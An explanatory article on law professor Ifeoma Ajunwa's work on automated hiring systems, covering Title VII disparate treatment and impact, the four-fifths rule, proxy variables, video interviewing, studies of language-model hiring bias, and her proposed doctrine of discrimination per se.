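# Ifeoma Ajunwa on algorithmic hiring and automated employment discrimination

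## Title VII, hiring software and Ajunwa's research

Ifeoma Ajunwa is an American law professor who studies automated hiring systems, meaning software that collects, filters, scores or ranks job applications. She argues that these systems can discriminate against applicants and hide the discrimination, and she treats the problem as a failure of law more than of engineering.

Ajunwa is mainly concerned with Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers with fifteen or more employees to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call a group that shares one of these traits a protected class. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 cover age and disability separately, and both laws come up in disputes over hiring software.

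Congress wrote Title VII long before employers used software to score résumés, but Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute, thinks the old test still fits. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) asks of any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Much of Ajunwa's work concerns how hard it is for a rejected applicant to get a judge to consider that question.

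### Three levels of automation

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers screen applicants with algorithms, and that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 use algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue. The first figure, which comes from the World Economic Forum, is loose because "algorithm" can mean anything from a keyword search to software that grades videos. In *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems*, Ajunwa (2021) sorts hiring software by how much human intervention it allows.

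Applicant tracking systems leave the most evidence of how applicants were screened. They search résumés for keywords; Ajunwa's example is CleverStaff. A recruiter filling a warehouse job might enter "forklift" and "inventory", and the program selects the résumés that contain those words. It would miss an applicant who wrote "lift truck", but the recruiter can say which keywords they chose and why.

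Developers build a ranking model by fitting a statistical model to patterns in old résumés, without anyone writing down the criteria. The model scores each new résumé, and the employer receives a sorted list of hundreds or thousands of people and may never look past the top. Amazon trained such a model on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and scrapped it when it showed bias against women. Such a model can pick up proxy variables, which are neutral-looking inputs that track a protected trait closely enough to stand in for it.

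The most automated level is the scored video interview, and HireVue is its best-known seller. Ajunwa described the process in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Ifeoma Ajunwa on the Quantified Worker*. The candidate, who has usually already got past a résumé parser, sits alone facing a camera and answers questions that appear as text on the screen, with a time limit for each answer. Software often then grades the recording. Many of the candidates she met in her research did not know this and assumed that a person would watch the video later. HireVue's system once analyzed facial movement along with word choice and tone, and the company claimed that it could read trustworthiness from signs such as a tightened lip. HireVue says it has stopped analyzing faces. Ajunwa replied in 2023 that many other vendors sell video interviewing, and that no federal law specifically forbids facial analysis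 in it.

Screening can start earlier, with the application form. Ajunwa gives the example of a 53-year-old man applying for a job that requires a college degree. The form's drop-down menu of graduation years goes back only to 2000, so he can't complete the form and is excluded without being scored or ranked.

In *The Algorithmic Capture of Employment and the Tertius Bifrons*, Ajunwa contrasts hiring software with older ways of hiring. Word-of-mouth recruitment could also be discriminatory, but a stranger could still turn up, meet the manager and plead their case. Now, she writes, software rejects most job seekers before a human manager hears from them.

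### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

An employer can violate Title VII in two ways. The first, disparate treatment, is intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait. The plaintiff has to prove the motive, although a court can sometimes infer it from the difference in treatment. A company that set its software to discard women's résumés would be liable on this theory. Few cases will look like that, because an employer that buys a ranking tool may not intend to exclude anyone, or may have an intent that no outsider could prove.

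Disparate impact covers neutral-looking practices that fall more heavily on a protected class, whatever the employer intended. The doctrine comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on intelligence tests for jobs at a generating plant and for transfers within it. Black employees sued over the requirements, which excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers and were not designed to measure whether anyone could learn a particular job. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the justices unanimously ruled for the employees. They held that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them, and that good intentions did not excuse procedures that worked as "built-in headwinds" against a group.

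People who write about hiring software understandably keep returning to *Griggs*. A diploma requirement like the one in that case works much like a keyword filter. Both apply one rule to every applicant, and the rule may have little to do with the work.

The Supreme Court made these cases harder to win in 1989, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a suit over an Alaska salmon cannery where most of the cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the better jobs went to white workers. The Court held that plaintiffs could not rely on raw workforce statistics alone and had to identify the specific practice responsible. It also held that the employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the plaintiff then had to persuade the court that the justification failed. Congress reversed the second holding in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but kept the first.

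Disparate impact claims under Title VII follow a three-step procedure, now in the statute at 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k). For example, a delivery company's software might reject anyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history, and women might fail this filter much more often than men.

1. The plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. Here she would have to tie the difference to the gap rule itself, and rule out other causes such as a separate driving-record check.
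2. The burden then moves to the employer, who must show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. The company might try to prove that people with long gaps make worse drivers.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the company equally well with less disparate impact, and that the company refuses to adopt. A short road test might be one.

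Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity", and how much an employer has to prove at the second step depends on what those terms mean, which is now in dispute. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch on law, sets out the same three steps but interprets each in the employer's favor. Plaintiffs would need to show specific causation from the complaint onward. Employers would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and selection procedures such as aptitude tests would initially be presumed job-related. Any alternative would have to be as effective as the original practice, taking cost into account. On this reading, the delivery company could probably defend its gap rule by saying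 that steady work suggests reliability, without studying its own drivers.

The opinion makes a constitutional argument. It reasons that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer who fears liability will be tempted to adjust its decisions by race until outcomes look even, and that the government may not push employers into doing that. It relies mainly on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that New Haven, Connecticut, engaged in disparate treatment when it discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outscored the others. The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that disparate impact can only be a way to detect hidden intent.

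Former EEOC leaders reply that the Supreme Court has for years treated the two kinds of claim as compatible, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Antonin Scalia wrote alone. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, a briefing by the law firm Husch Blackwell, summarizes their argument. The argument has merit. The *Ricci* majority left disparate impact liability in place and required that, when the two kinds of claim conflict, the employer have a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable. *Griggs* is also hard to reconcile with an intent-only reading, since Duke Power lost without any finding of intent. Still, the opinion's concern about employers' incentives is legitimate, and New Haven's conduct is an example of the problem.

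An Office of Legal Counsel opinion guides federal agencies, but it cannot amend Title VII or overrule the Supreme Court, and private applicants can still sue.

### The four-fifths rule

To get through the first step, a plaintiff needs a way to measure the disparity. The usual measure is the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. The rule compares selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who pass a given stage of hiring. Agencies generally regard a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact (EEOC, 2024).

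Say 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 100 of the men and 35 of the women:

- Men's selection rate: 100 / 200 = 50%
- Women's selection rate: 35 / 100 = 35%
- Ratio: 35 / 50 = 0.70

The ratio is below 0.80, so this counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the software had advanced 40 women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and the employer would have passed.

The 80% line is a rule of thumb, and the Guidelines let agencies depart from it in both directions. If only 20 men and 10 women had applied, and 10 men and 3 women had advanced, the ratio would be 0.60, well below the line, but chance could easily account for the gap with so few people. With 20,000 men and 10,000 women, and selection rates of 50% and 45%, the ratio would be 0.90, above the line, yet chance would almost never produce a gap that size. Agencies may treat a smaller difference as adverse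 impact when it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. For software that screens applicants by the thousand, statistical significance will often be easy to show, and the argument will be about whether five percentage points matter in practice.

It also matters which stage of hiring one measures. Under the Guidelines, agencies begin with the whole process, the "bottom line". If it shows no adverse impact, they will usually leave its parts alone. So they could overlook a résumé ranker that rejects too many women if a later round of interviews favored the women who got through. This policy covers only where agencies direct their effort, and it does not stop a rejected applicant from suing over the ranker.

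Employers are supposed to keep records of selection rates by race and sex. If an employer has kept none and a group is underrepresented in its workforce, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data. An employer that fails the four-fifths test does not automatically lose, but it must justify the practice at the second step.

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), a technical assistance document, discusses how these existing requirements may apply to AI selection tools. The requirements may not last much longer, because the EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. The National Law Review reported a projected final action in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, but the agency had not issued a final rule at the time of that report. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The Office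 of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, has already dropped the Guidelines from its regulations, as of July 31, 2026. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* describes the practical effect on private employers as limited.

Rescission would remove an official benchmark that employers and their software vendors have used for decades. It would not end disparate impact claims, because the 80% figure is not in Title VII. Plaintiffs would still have to prove a disparity, and judges could still use the ratio.

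### Ajunwa's career and writings

Ajunwa is the Asa Griggs Candler Professor of Law at Emory University in Atlanta, where, according to her website, she also founded and directs a program on AI and the future of work. Her doctoral dissertation at Columbia University was about how formerly incarcerated people reenter society. She told Hendrix that her interviews with them alerted her to how far automated hiring had spread and how it might discriminate. When she became a law professor, she decided to find out what these programs were doing and how they fitted with antidiscrimination law. A criminal record is not a protected trait under Title VII, so applicants like those she interviewed, if rejected because of their records, usually need to bring a disparate impact claim and show that the screen disproportionately excludes a protected class.

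Her main works on hiring are these:

- *Platforms at Work* (2019), a book chapter with Daniel Greene on automated hiring platforms as a new kind of intermediary between employers and workers.
- *Age Discrimination by Platforms* (2019).
- *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (2020), on how employers adopt software to reduce human bias and can end up amplifying it.
- *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (2021), which makes the case for regular bias audits, meaning checks of a system's results for unequal effects on protected classes. NBL Top 100 gives the citation as 34 Harv. J.L. & Tech. 621. The UNC School of Law listed the article before publication as "The Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring". A third title, "Automated Employment Discrimination", also circulates with a citation to volume 34 of the same journal. It is probably an earlier name for this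 article, though neither of those lists uses it.
- *Automated Video Interviewing as the New Phrenology*, which she posted in 2021 and published in 2022.
- *The Quantified Worker* (2023), a book on technology and law in the workplace that took her about six years, with starts and stops. Roughly three of its chapters deal with automated hiring.

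## How hiring software reproduces bias: Ajunwa's account, 2016 to 2022

Vendors sold the early hiring platforms as a way to take prejudice out of recruitment. For *Platforms at Work*, Ajunwa and Greene (2019) collected 135 texts from trade publications, the popular press and corporate archives to trace the platforms' development from 1990 to 2006. They examined how people described the products (critical discourse analysis) and what the designs made easy or hard (affordance critique).

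One vendor, Unicru, told employers in its manuals to "clone your best people". An employer would identify its top sellers from company records and look for applicants who resembled them. But if a store has mostly hired young white men, most of its top sellers will be young white men, and choosing similar applicants will reproduce the existing staff. Ajunwa and Greene concluded that an algorithm's definition of "fit" can itself be biased. Because manuals and advertisements don't record who got hired, Ajunwa and Greene could use them to explain how bias might enter hiring, but not to count how many people were denied jobs because of it.

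The platforms also gave managers standardized data that they could move around the company, and more information about workers than workers had about them. Job seekers had little choice about using the platforms. Ajunwa and Greene surveyed the top twenty private employers in the Fortune 500, mostly retailers, and found that people had to apply for retail jobs online, where software sorted them first.

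### Why employers trust the output

In *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (2020), Ajunwa uses the term "algorithmic capture" for a situation in which people believe that algorithms are fairer and more efficient than humans, and nobody takes responsibility for bad results. She attributes this situation partly to a belief that data are objective. She counters that belief by citing the researcher Kate Crawford, who points out that people design data sets and that some groups leave fewer records than others.

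Employers may also treat data as an oracle, accepting a result without asking what explains it. Ajunwa imagines a company that trains a model on the résumés of its ten best performers. All ten are men who list rock climbing as a hobby, so the model selects for male rock climbers. In a real case described by the employment lawyer Mark Girouard, a client's audit of a résumé-screening tool found that the two best predictors of job performance were being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse. Since most Jareds are white men, Ajunwa counts this as race and sex discrimination by proxy. The audit led the client to decide against using the tool.

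An employer could exploit the same trust by using data to disguise intentional discrimination, which Ajunwa calls "data-laundering." It could choose training data that it knows to be incomplete, or variables that it knows will exclude a group, and then blame the model. This would be disparate treatment, but a rejected applicant would find it very hard to prove. Ajunwa takes the idea from the scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who call it masking, and she presents it as a risk without documenting a case in hiring.

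### A legal problem

Ajunwa thinks much algorithmic bias comes from the hiring criteria employers choose. Engineers usually treat the bias as a defect to repair, which she thinks overlooks this source. They can make a model apply the criteria consistently to everyone, but that doesn't fix bad criteria, and American law gives employers wide freedom to choose them.

Ajunwa cites several empirical studies of this deference. Kevin Clermont and Stewart Schwab found that employment discrimination plaintiffs get fewer early settlements than other plaintiffs, win less often at trial and do worse on appeal. Wendy Parker studied 659 race discrimination cases and concluded that judges tend to assume such claims have no merit. Low success rates alone don't prove deference, since weak cases would produce them too, but Parker's conclusion is about the judges' attitudes.

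"Cultural fit" is Ajunwa's main example of a criterion that courts should examine more closely. In a 2016 survey by the recruiting company Jobvite, 60% of recruiters rated it as highly important, compared with 19% for grades. The term can mean almost anything, including a gut feeling that someone belongs. Software turns "fit" into a fixed rule, often taken from current employees' résumés, and applies it to every applicant, whereas a human interviewer can change their mind when a criterion turns out to be irrelevant.

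Ajunwa discusses *Natay v. Murray School District* (2005) to show how courts handle fit. Natay was the only Native American among 47 newly hired provisional teachers, and the only one whose contract the district did not renew. Her principal had told her that she was "geographically, racially, culturally, and socially out of place". The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, still ruled for the district because the superintendent had made the final decision, and Natay could not show that he was prejudiced or had simply adopted the principal's view.

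The case supports Ajunwa's argument less than she suggests. The outcome depended on who made the decision, and the court did not have to say whether cultural fit is a legitimate criterion. The case does show how easily a prejudiced opinion can become hard to trace when someone else signs the rejection, and hiring software adds another step between the two.

Ajunwa proposes that every criterion in hiring software should have to help predict whether a person can do the job. Title VII already requires employers to show that a criterion is job-related, but only after a plaintiff has proved a disparate impact. Ajunwa would require it from the start. She cites some evidence for keeping cultural fit as a criterion, including a study of 38 interviewers which found that they could judge it with significant accuracy. But she also cites a study from Stanford and Berkeley which found that the ability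 to adapt to a new culture mattered more for long-term success than fitting in on arrival.

### The two-faced third

Ajunwa describes the hiring platform as a *tertius bifrons*, "the two-faced third", a broker that appears to work for both sides while it serves one of them and itself. She builds on the sociologist Georg Simmel's work on brokers and on two types from the literature that followed. A *tertius iungens*, "the third who joins", brings two parties together for their mutual benefit, while a *tertius gaudens*, "the third who enjoys", profits by keeping them apart. Only the employer can customize the hiring platform, though applicants may think of it as a neutral go-between. The convenient online form encourages them to trust a system whose main function is to reject most of them.

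Some of her evidence comes from job advertising. *The Rise of Platform Authoritarianism* (Ajunwa, 2018) describes Mark Edelstein, an unemployed social media strategist aged 58, who never saw a Facebook advertisement for a social media director because the employer had aimed it at users aged 27 to 40. Facebook also let employers upload a list of their workers and advertise to a "Lookalike Audience" of similar users, which resembles Unicru's cloning. In a 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to stop employers from targeting job advertisements by age, gender or race.

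Ajunwa argues that if a hiring platform is a broker that favors one side, the law should consider holding its maker liable as well as the employer. She borrows from Jack Balkin's idea of an "information fiduciary", a business that owes special duties to the people whose data it collects. Balkin compares this relationship to the one between doctor and patient. Ajunwa thinks the comparison is too kind to hiring platforms, but she agrees that they should owe applicants a duty.

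### Training data and proxy variables

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known case of a model learning from a skewed workforce. A team in Edinburgh built 500 computer models that picked up about 50,000 key terms from past candidates' résumés, then searched the web for people to recommend. Within a year the engineers noticed that the system downgraded résumés containing the word "women's" and filtered out graduates of two women-only colleges. A model can show this bias without a field for sex. Ajunwa notes the irony that the software put the disparity into concrete numbers, which antidiscrimination law can deal with more easily than a manager's vague preference.

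Deleting the word "women's" would not have solved the problem, because many other details correlate with sex or race. Ajunwa's examples include criminal records, gaps in employment and commute length. In the hardest cases, a variable predicts both job performance and group membership, so the employer can't remove it without losing useful information.

A personality test can be a proxy for disability. Kyle Behm, a college student with a near-perfect SAT score and a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for minimum-wage jobs at supermarkets and other stores. The stores all used a test modeled on the Five Factor Model, and each rejected him.

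Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how much demographic information remains in a résumé without a name. They wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants with the same qualifications by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnic groups and two genders. One variant might mention volunteering at a mosque, and another might mention building custom PCs. Eighteen language models identified ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and gender with scores of 0.911 to 0.980, where 1 is perfect. Most of the ethnic information came from the languages. When the researchers also removed these, one model's score for ethnicity fell from 0.972 to 0.130.

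The models also favored résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men, so they either used what they had inferred or at least reacted to the same details. The researchers chose stereotypical markers, so ordinary résumés would probably reveal less. Even so, the experiment supports Ajunwa's claim that removing protected traits doesn't remove their influence.

### Applications that leave no record

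Besides the menu of graduation years, Ajunwa gives another example of a form that shuts people out. A woman applies to be a salesclerk at a store that is open from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. Her children are in school until 3 p.m., so she enters her availability as 9 to 3 on weekdays. The form returns an error message, as if she hadn't completed the section. She refreshes the page, restarts her computer and finally gives up, and the system may keep no record that she tried.

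This can affect the statistics, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 men and 100 women start an application that rejects anyone who can work only during the day. Ninety men and 60 women get through, and half of those men and half of those women then advance.

| | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the form | 100 | 100 | |
| Get through the form | 90 | 60 | |
| Advance | 45 | 30 | |
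| Recorded selection rate | 45/90 = 50% | 30/60 = 50% | 1.00 |
| True selection rate | 45/100 = 45% | 30/100 = 30% | 0.67 |

The employer's records show perfect equality. The true ratio is well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, but calculating it requires knowing about the 50 people who never finished. Even a complete log would need interpreting, because some of them may have left for other reasons. An employer that needed evening staff could also defend the question as job-related. Nobody can say how common such losses are without the records that Ajunwa says may not exist.

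### Scoring faces and voices

The software used in automated video interviews may measure some groups less accurately than others, and what it measures may have nothing to do with the job.

Ajunwa writes that developers train many of these systems on white men's faces and voices, so the software may misread the expressions or tone of anyone else. HR Brew's *One-way video interviews are impersonal, candidates say, and raise privacy concerns* describes a 2018 study by Lauren Rhue, who tested two general-purpose facial-analysis programs, from Microsoft and Megvii, on pictures of professional basketball players. One program rated Black players as angrier than white players, and the other rated them as more contemptuous. The study did not measure hiring decisions.

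Better training data would not fix the second problem. In *Automated Video Interviewing as the New Phrenology*, Ajunwa compares automated video interviewing to the pseudoscience of reading character from the shape of the skull, which made racist exclusion look scientific. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research center, had made a similar complaint in The Washington Post's *HireVue's AI face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (2019), calling face and voice scoring "pseudoscience". Loren Larsen, HireVue's chief technology officer, replied that most AI researchers know little about workers' psychology.

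The comparison with phrenology fits facial analysis better than it fits other hiring software. HireVue dropped facial analysis in 2021. Another vendor, myInterview, told HR Brew that its software analyzes interview transcripts for signs of five personality traits. Its psychologists had watched more than 30,000 interviews to produce the training examples. Scoring a transcript is more like marking a written test, and an employer could check whether the scores predict good work. But the model learns from the psychologists' judgments, including any prejudice in them. Spark Hire sells video interviewing software without AI scoring, partly because of the legal risk to its customers.

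Ajunwa wants rules that apply to the design of such products before anyone uses them, and she suggested basing them on the Uniform Guidelines. The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines, which makes them a much weaker basis for new rules than they were in 2022.

### Are algorithms less biased than recruiters?

The legal scholar Stephanie Bornstein thinks critics have concentrated too much on what can go wrong. In *Antidiscriminatory Algorithms* (2018), she argues that software can suppress the stereotypes that affect human decisions if employers are careful about the data. She had gone further in *Reckless Discrimination* (2017), arguing that an employer should be liable if it knows implicit bias may be affecting its decisions and doesn't try to prevent it.

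Ajunwa also presents the evidence that Alex Miller collected in a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article. In one study, a job-screening algorithm favored "nontraditional" candidates much more than human screeners did, and was less biased against groups underrepresented at the firm. Miller found similar results for credit, criminal justice and other fields. He accepts that the training data reflected past prejudice, but argues that the people the algorithms replaced were worse.

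Ajunwa answers that a few early studies of a new technology are not enough to settle whether humans or algorithms are more biased. Doing so would require long-term research in several industries, with adequate controls. She also calls the choice between humans and algorithms a false binary, since people choose the training data and decide which variables count. She compares hiring algorithms to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "machine" with a human player hidden inside. Ajunwa argues that the law should correct biased software whether or not a human would have done worse.

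Ajunwa is partly right that the comparison with human reviewers is irrelevant to the law, because an employer can't excuse a discriminatory test by saying that its managers are bigots. But she overstates the point. At the third step of a disparate impact case, the plaintiff can propose an alternative, and human review might be one. The comparison also matters in practice, because employers must choose whether software or people read the résumés first, even if people are involved either way.

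Ajunwa's strongest argument is that a flawed model can repeat the same mistake across thousands of résumés, while one prejudiced manager can reject only so many people. But human prejudice also adds up when many managers share it. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms and found that employers contacted applicants with distinctively White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. A vendor can also fix a model for every applicant at once, which is impossible with prejudice spread across many managers.

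### Experiments with language models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated that experiment with language models in place of employers. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and created pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. Each of 14 models judged 24,024 pairs, answering yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone screen. A similar test compared men and women. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for five of the models. A plus sign means the model favored White or male candidates.

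| Model and release date | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favored White or male candidates. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers trying to make models behave well first overcorrected and then moved toward neutrality. They did not test this explanation, and they had only one model from before 2024.

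They also note that GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap was larger than the within-employer gap in the experiment with real firms, which was 1.6 points after allowing for employer and occupation. The model's gap was almost the same as the experiment's overall gap of 2.1 points. Percentage points are a poor basis for comparison, though, because the model approved 91% of candidates. That works out at about 92% of White-named candidates and 90% of Black-named ones, a ratio of 0.98. In the original experiment of this kind, published by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan in 2004, employers in Boston and Chicago called White-named applicants 50% more often than Black-named ones, a ratio of 0.67. By the same arithmetic, Claude 3 Haiku approved about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79, which is just under the four-fifths line.

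These results support Bornstein more than Ajunwa on the narrow question of whether software must repeat old prejudices. But Title VII also protects white and male applicants, and an employer could not have predicted the size or direction of the gap without testing its own model.

Testing a model on résumés alone may not be enough either. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that leading models showed little bias in simple hiring tests when their instructions warned against it. With the warnings still in place, adding realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, consistently in favor of Black and female candidates. Ajunwa had warned that a company's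 idea of its culture could lead to bias in hiring software, though she expected that bias to work against these candidates.

The models' written reasoning justified these decisions in neutral-sounding terms, so a recruiter reading it would not have noticed anything wrong. Removing names did not reliably eliminate the bias. A line mentioning membership in the alumni network of Morehouse College, a historically Black college, could be enough to bring it back.

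Karvonen and Marks found a technical remedy that worked. They located the patterns in a model's internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, and moved each candidate's values to a neutral midpoint. The gaps usually fell below one percentage point and always stayed under 2.5, and most of the models lost little general ability. This counts against Ajunwa's view that treating bias as a technical problem is misguided. However, the remedy requires access to a model's internals, which an employer that rents a finished product rarely has, and it would not help the salesclerk whose application never got past the form.

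## Why Title VII claims against hiring software fail, and the 2020 proposal of discrimination per se

To win a lawsuit, a rejected applicant has to prove that a particular hiring system discriminated, and showing that hiring software is often biased isn't enough. Ajunwa calls this standard of proof the greatest obstacle common to lawsuits over all automated hiring systems.

Disparate treatment claims usually fail for lack of a motive. A model that downgrades the word "women's" has no intent to discriminate, and the recruiter who relied on it may never have noticed the pattern. Disparate impact claims require no motive, but plaintiffs usually lose those too. In *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?* (2006), the law professor Michael Selmi counted the results of reported cases and found that plaintiffs won about a quarter of the time in district courts and about a fifth on appeal. They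 did best against written tests like those in *Griggs*. Selmi thinks judges in other cases were reluctant to find discrimination that nobody had intended.

Selmi's figures leave out settlements and predate machine-learning tools. Software that scores applicants is also more like a written test than a manager's hunch, so claims against it could do better than the average he found.

### What an applicant can't see

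Ajunwa discusses two suits that failed. In *Gladden v. Bolden* (2011), a rejected applicant sued NASA over a selection process that used software to rate applications, and a federal judge in Washington ruled for the agency. In *Vazirabadi v. Denver Health* (2018), an engineer of Iranian origin argued that a hospital's online application had collected details, such as his knowledge of Farsi, that revealed his national origin. He lost because he couldn't show that the hospital had used those details against him.

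Applicants know only their own results, and only the employer or its vendor has the numbers needed to calculate selection rates. A plaintiff can demand those numbers in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over evidence, but she first needs enough facts to make her complaint plausible, and many applicants never get that far. There has been little litigation over hiring tools. Experts cited by Wiessner (2026), in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, suggest this could be because many people don't know that an employer used AI, and because such cases are complex.

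The plaintiff must also name the particular practice that caused the disparity. Title VII lets her challenge the whole decision-making process as one practice if its parts "are not capable of separation for analysis". This exception seems likely to cover a single score that a model calculates from thousands of inputs. It is less useful against an employer that runs a keyword filter, then a ranking model, then a video interview, because an analyst with the records could measure each stage separately.

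Vendors often protect their models as trade secrets, so even the employer may not know what produced a score. Ajunwa also discusses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. Researchers worried that they would break it if they tested job sites with fake profiles in violation of the sites' terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge ruled that such testing would not violate the act.

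Trade secrecy is a weaker barrier than it looks, because a judge can order a company to disclose a secret to the plaintiff's lawyers and experts while forbidding them to publish it. For the first step of a disparate impact case, the plaintiff needs to know who applied and how the software scored them, and she may not need the model's code.

### Correlation with job success

Developers train many hiring models to predict whatever the employer counts as success, so an employer that pleads business necessity will often have evidence that the model's scores correlate with that measure.

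A hypothetical example shows why that shouldn't be enough. A company has 800 male and 400 female employees. Half of the men and none of the women played lacrosse. Managers give good ratings to half of the men who played, half of the men who didn't, and a quarter of the women.

| | Employees | Good ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who played lacrosse | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Men who did not | 400 | 200 | 50% |
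| Women (none played) | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| Everyone who played | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Everyone who did not | 800 | 300 | 37.5% |

Across the company, lacrosse predicts good ratings, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. But among the men, playing lacrosse makes no difference to ratings. It predicts ratings only because it is a proxy for being male, and the managers rate men more highly, so if the managers are prejudiced, the model has learned their prejudice.

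James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich deal with this problem in *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (2017), which they wrote as the opinion of an imaginary court. They argue that once a plaintiff has shown a disparate impact, the employer should have to explain why its model predicts good work. Ajunwa cites the article as one of the works she builds on.

The Uniform Guidelines already ask for more than a bare correlation. They recognize three kinds of validation, meaning evidence that a selection procedure is related to the job:

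- **Criterion-related validation** compares scores with a measure of performance, such as sales or supervisors' ratings. The relationship should be statistically significant, and the measure should reflect important parts of the job.
- **Content validation** shows that the test is a representative sample of the work. A typing test for a typist is the standard example.
- **Construct validation** shows that the test measures an underlying trait and that the trait matters for the job.

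Criterion-related validation is based on correlation, so the lacrosse model could pass a careless study. Under the Guidelines, employers should therefore examine supervisors' ratings for bias. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a paper mill's validation study partly because it relied on ratings that supervisors had given under a vague standard. The Guidelines also don't accept a vendor's reputation or marketing in place of evidence, and they don't allow content validation for traits such as personality and leadership. A company selling personality scores from video interviews would need one of the harder methods.

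Employers also don't always win on business necessity. Burrows gives the example of a trucking company that refused to hire some women as drivers solely because of a test. Many of them had already done the work successfully, and the company had no evidence that the test was related to the job. The EEOC won relief for the women. The defense is easy to establish mainly where a judge accepts a plausible explanation in place of a study, as the Office of Legal Counsel now recommends.

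### Discrimination per se

In 2020 Ajunwa proposed a third claim alongside disparate treatment and disparate impact. She called it discrimination per se, after the tort doctrine of negligence per se. Under that doctrine, someone who breaks a safety law has automatically failed to take reasonable care. For example, a driver who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian can't argue that running it was reasonable.

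Her claim would work as follows:

1. The plaintiff identifies a hiring practice and alleges that it is so egregious that it amounts to discrimination in itself. Ajunwa's example is the use of proxy variables that harm a protected class or have the potential to do so.
2. If the court agrees, the burden of proof moves to the employer, which must show that the practice is not discriminatory.
3. The employer can still win. It could presumably produce its selection rates to show that no disparity exists, or a validation study to show that the variable measures ability to do the job.

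The woman whom the delivery company rejected for a gap in her work history would begin by arguing that such gaps are a well-known proxy for sex, because women more often leave work to raise children. She would no longer have to begin with statistics she doesn't have, and her argument would require the company to open its records.

Ajunwa leaves courts to decide, case by case, which practices are egregious enough to count as discrimination per se. In her abstract, the trigger is instead an employer's failure to audit its hiring platform and correct any disparate impact. That failure is prima facie evidence of discriminatory intent, meaning it proves intent unless the employer rebuts it. Another version of the abstract proposes only that the failure "could serve" as such evidence, leading to the new doctrine.

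The two versions would affect different employers. A warehouse that has never audited its search for the word "forklift" would fail the test in the abstract, although the search is hardly egregious. A firm that audits its software every year and finds no disparity would pass that test, but if it scores applicants by their commutes, it might still have to defend that score under the version in the body of the article.

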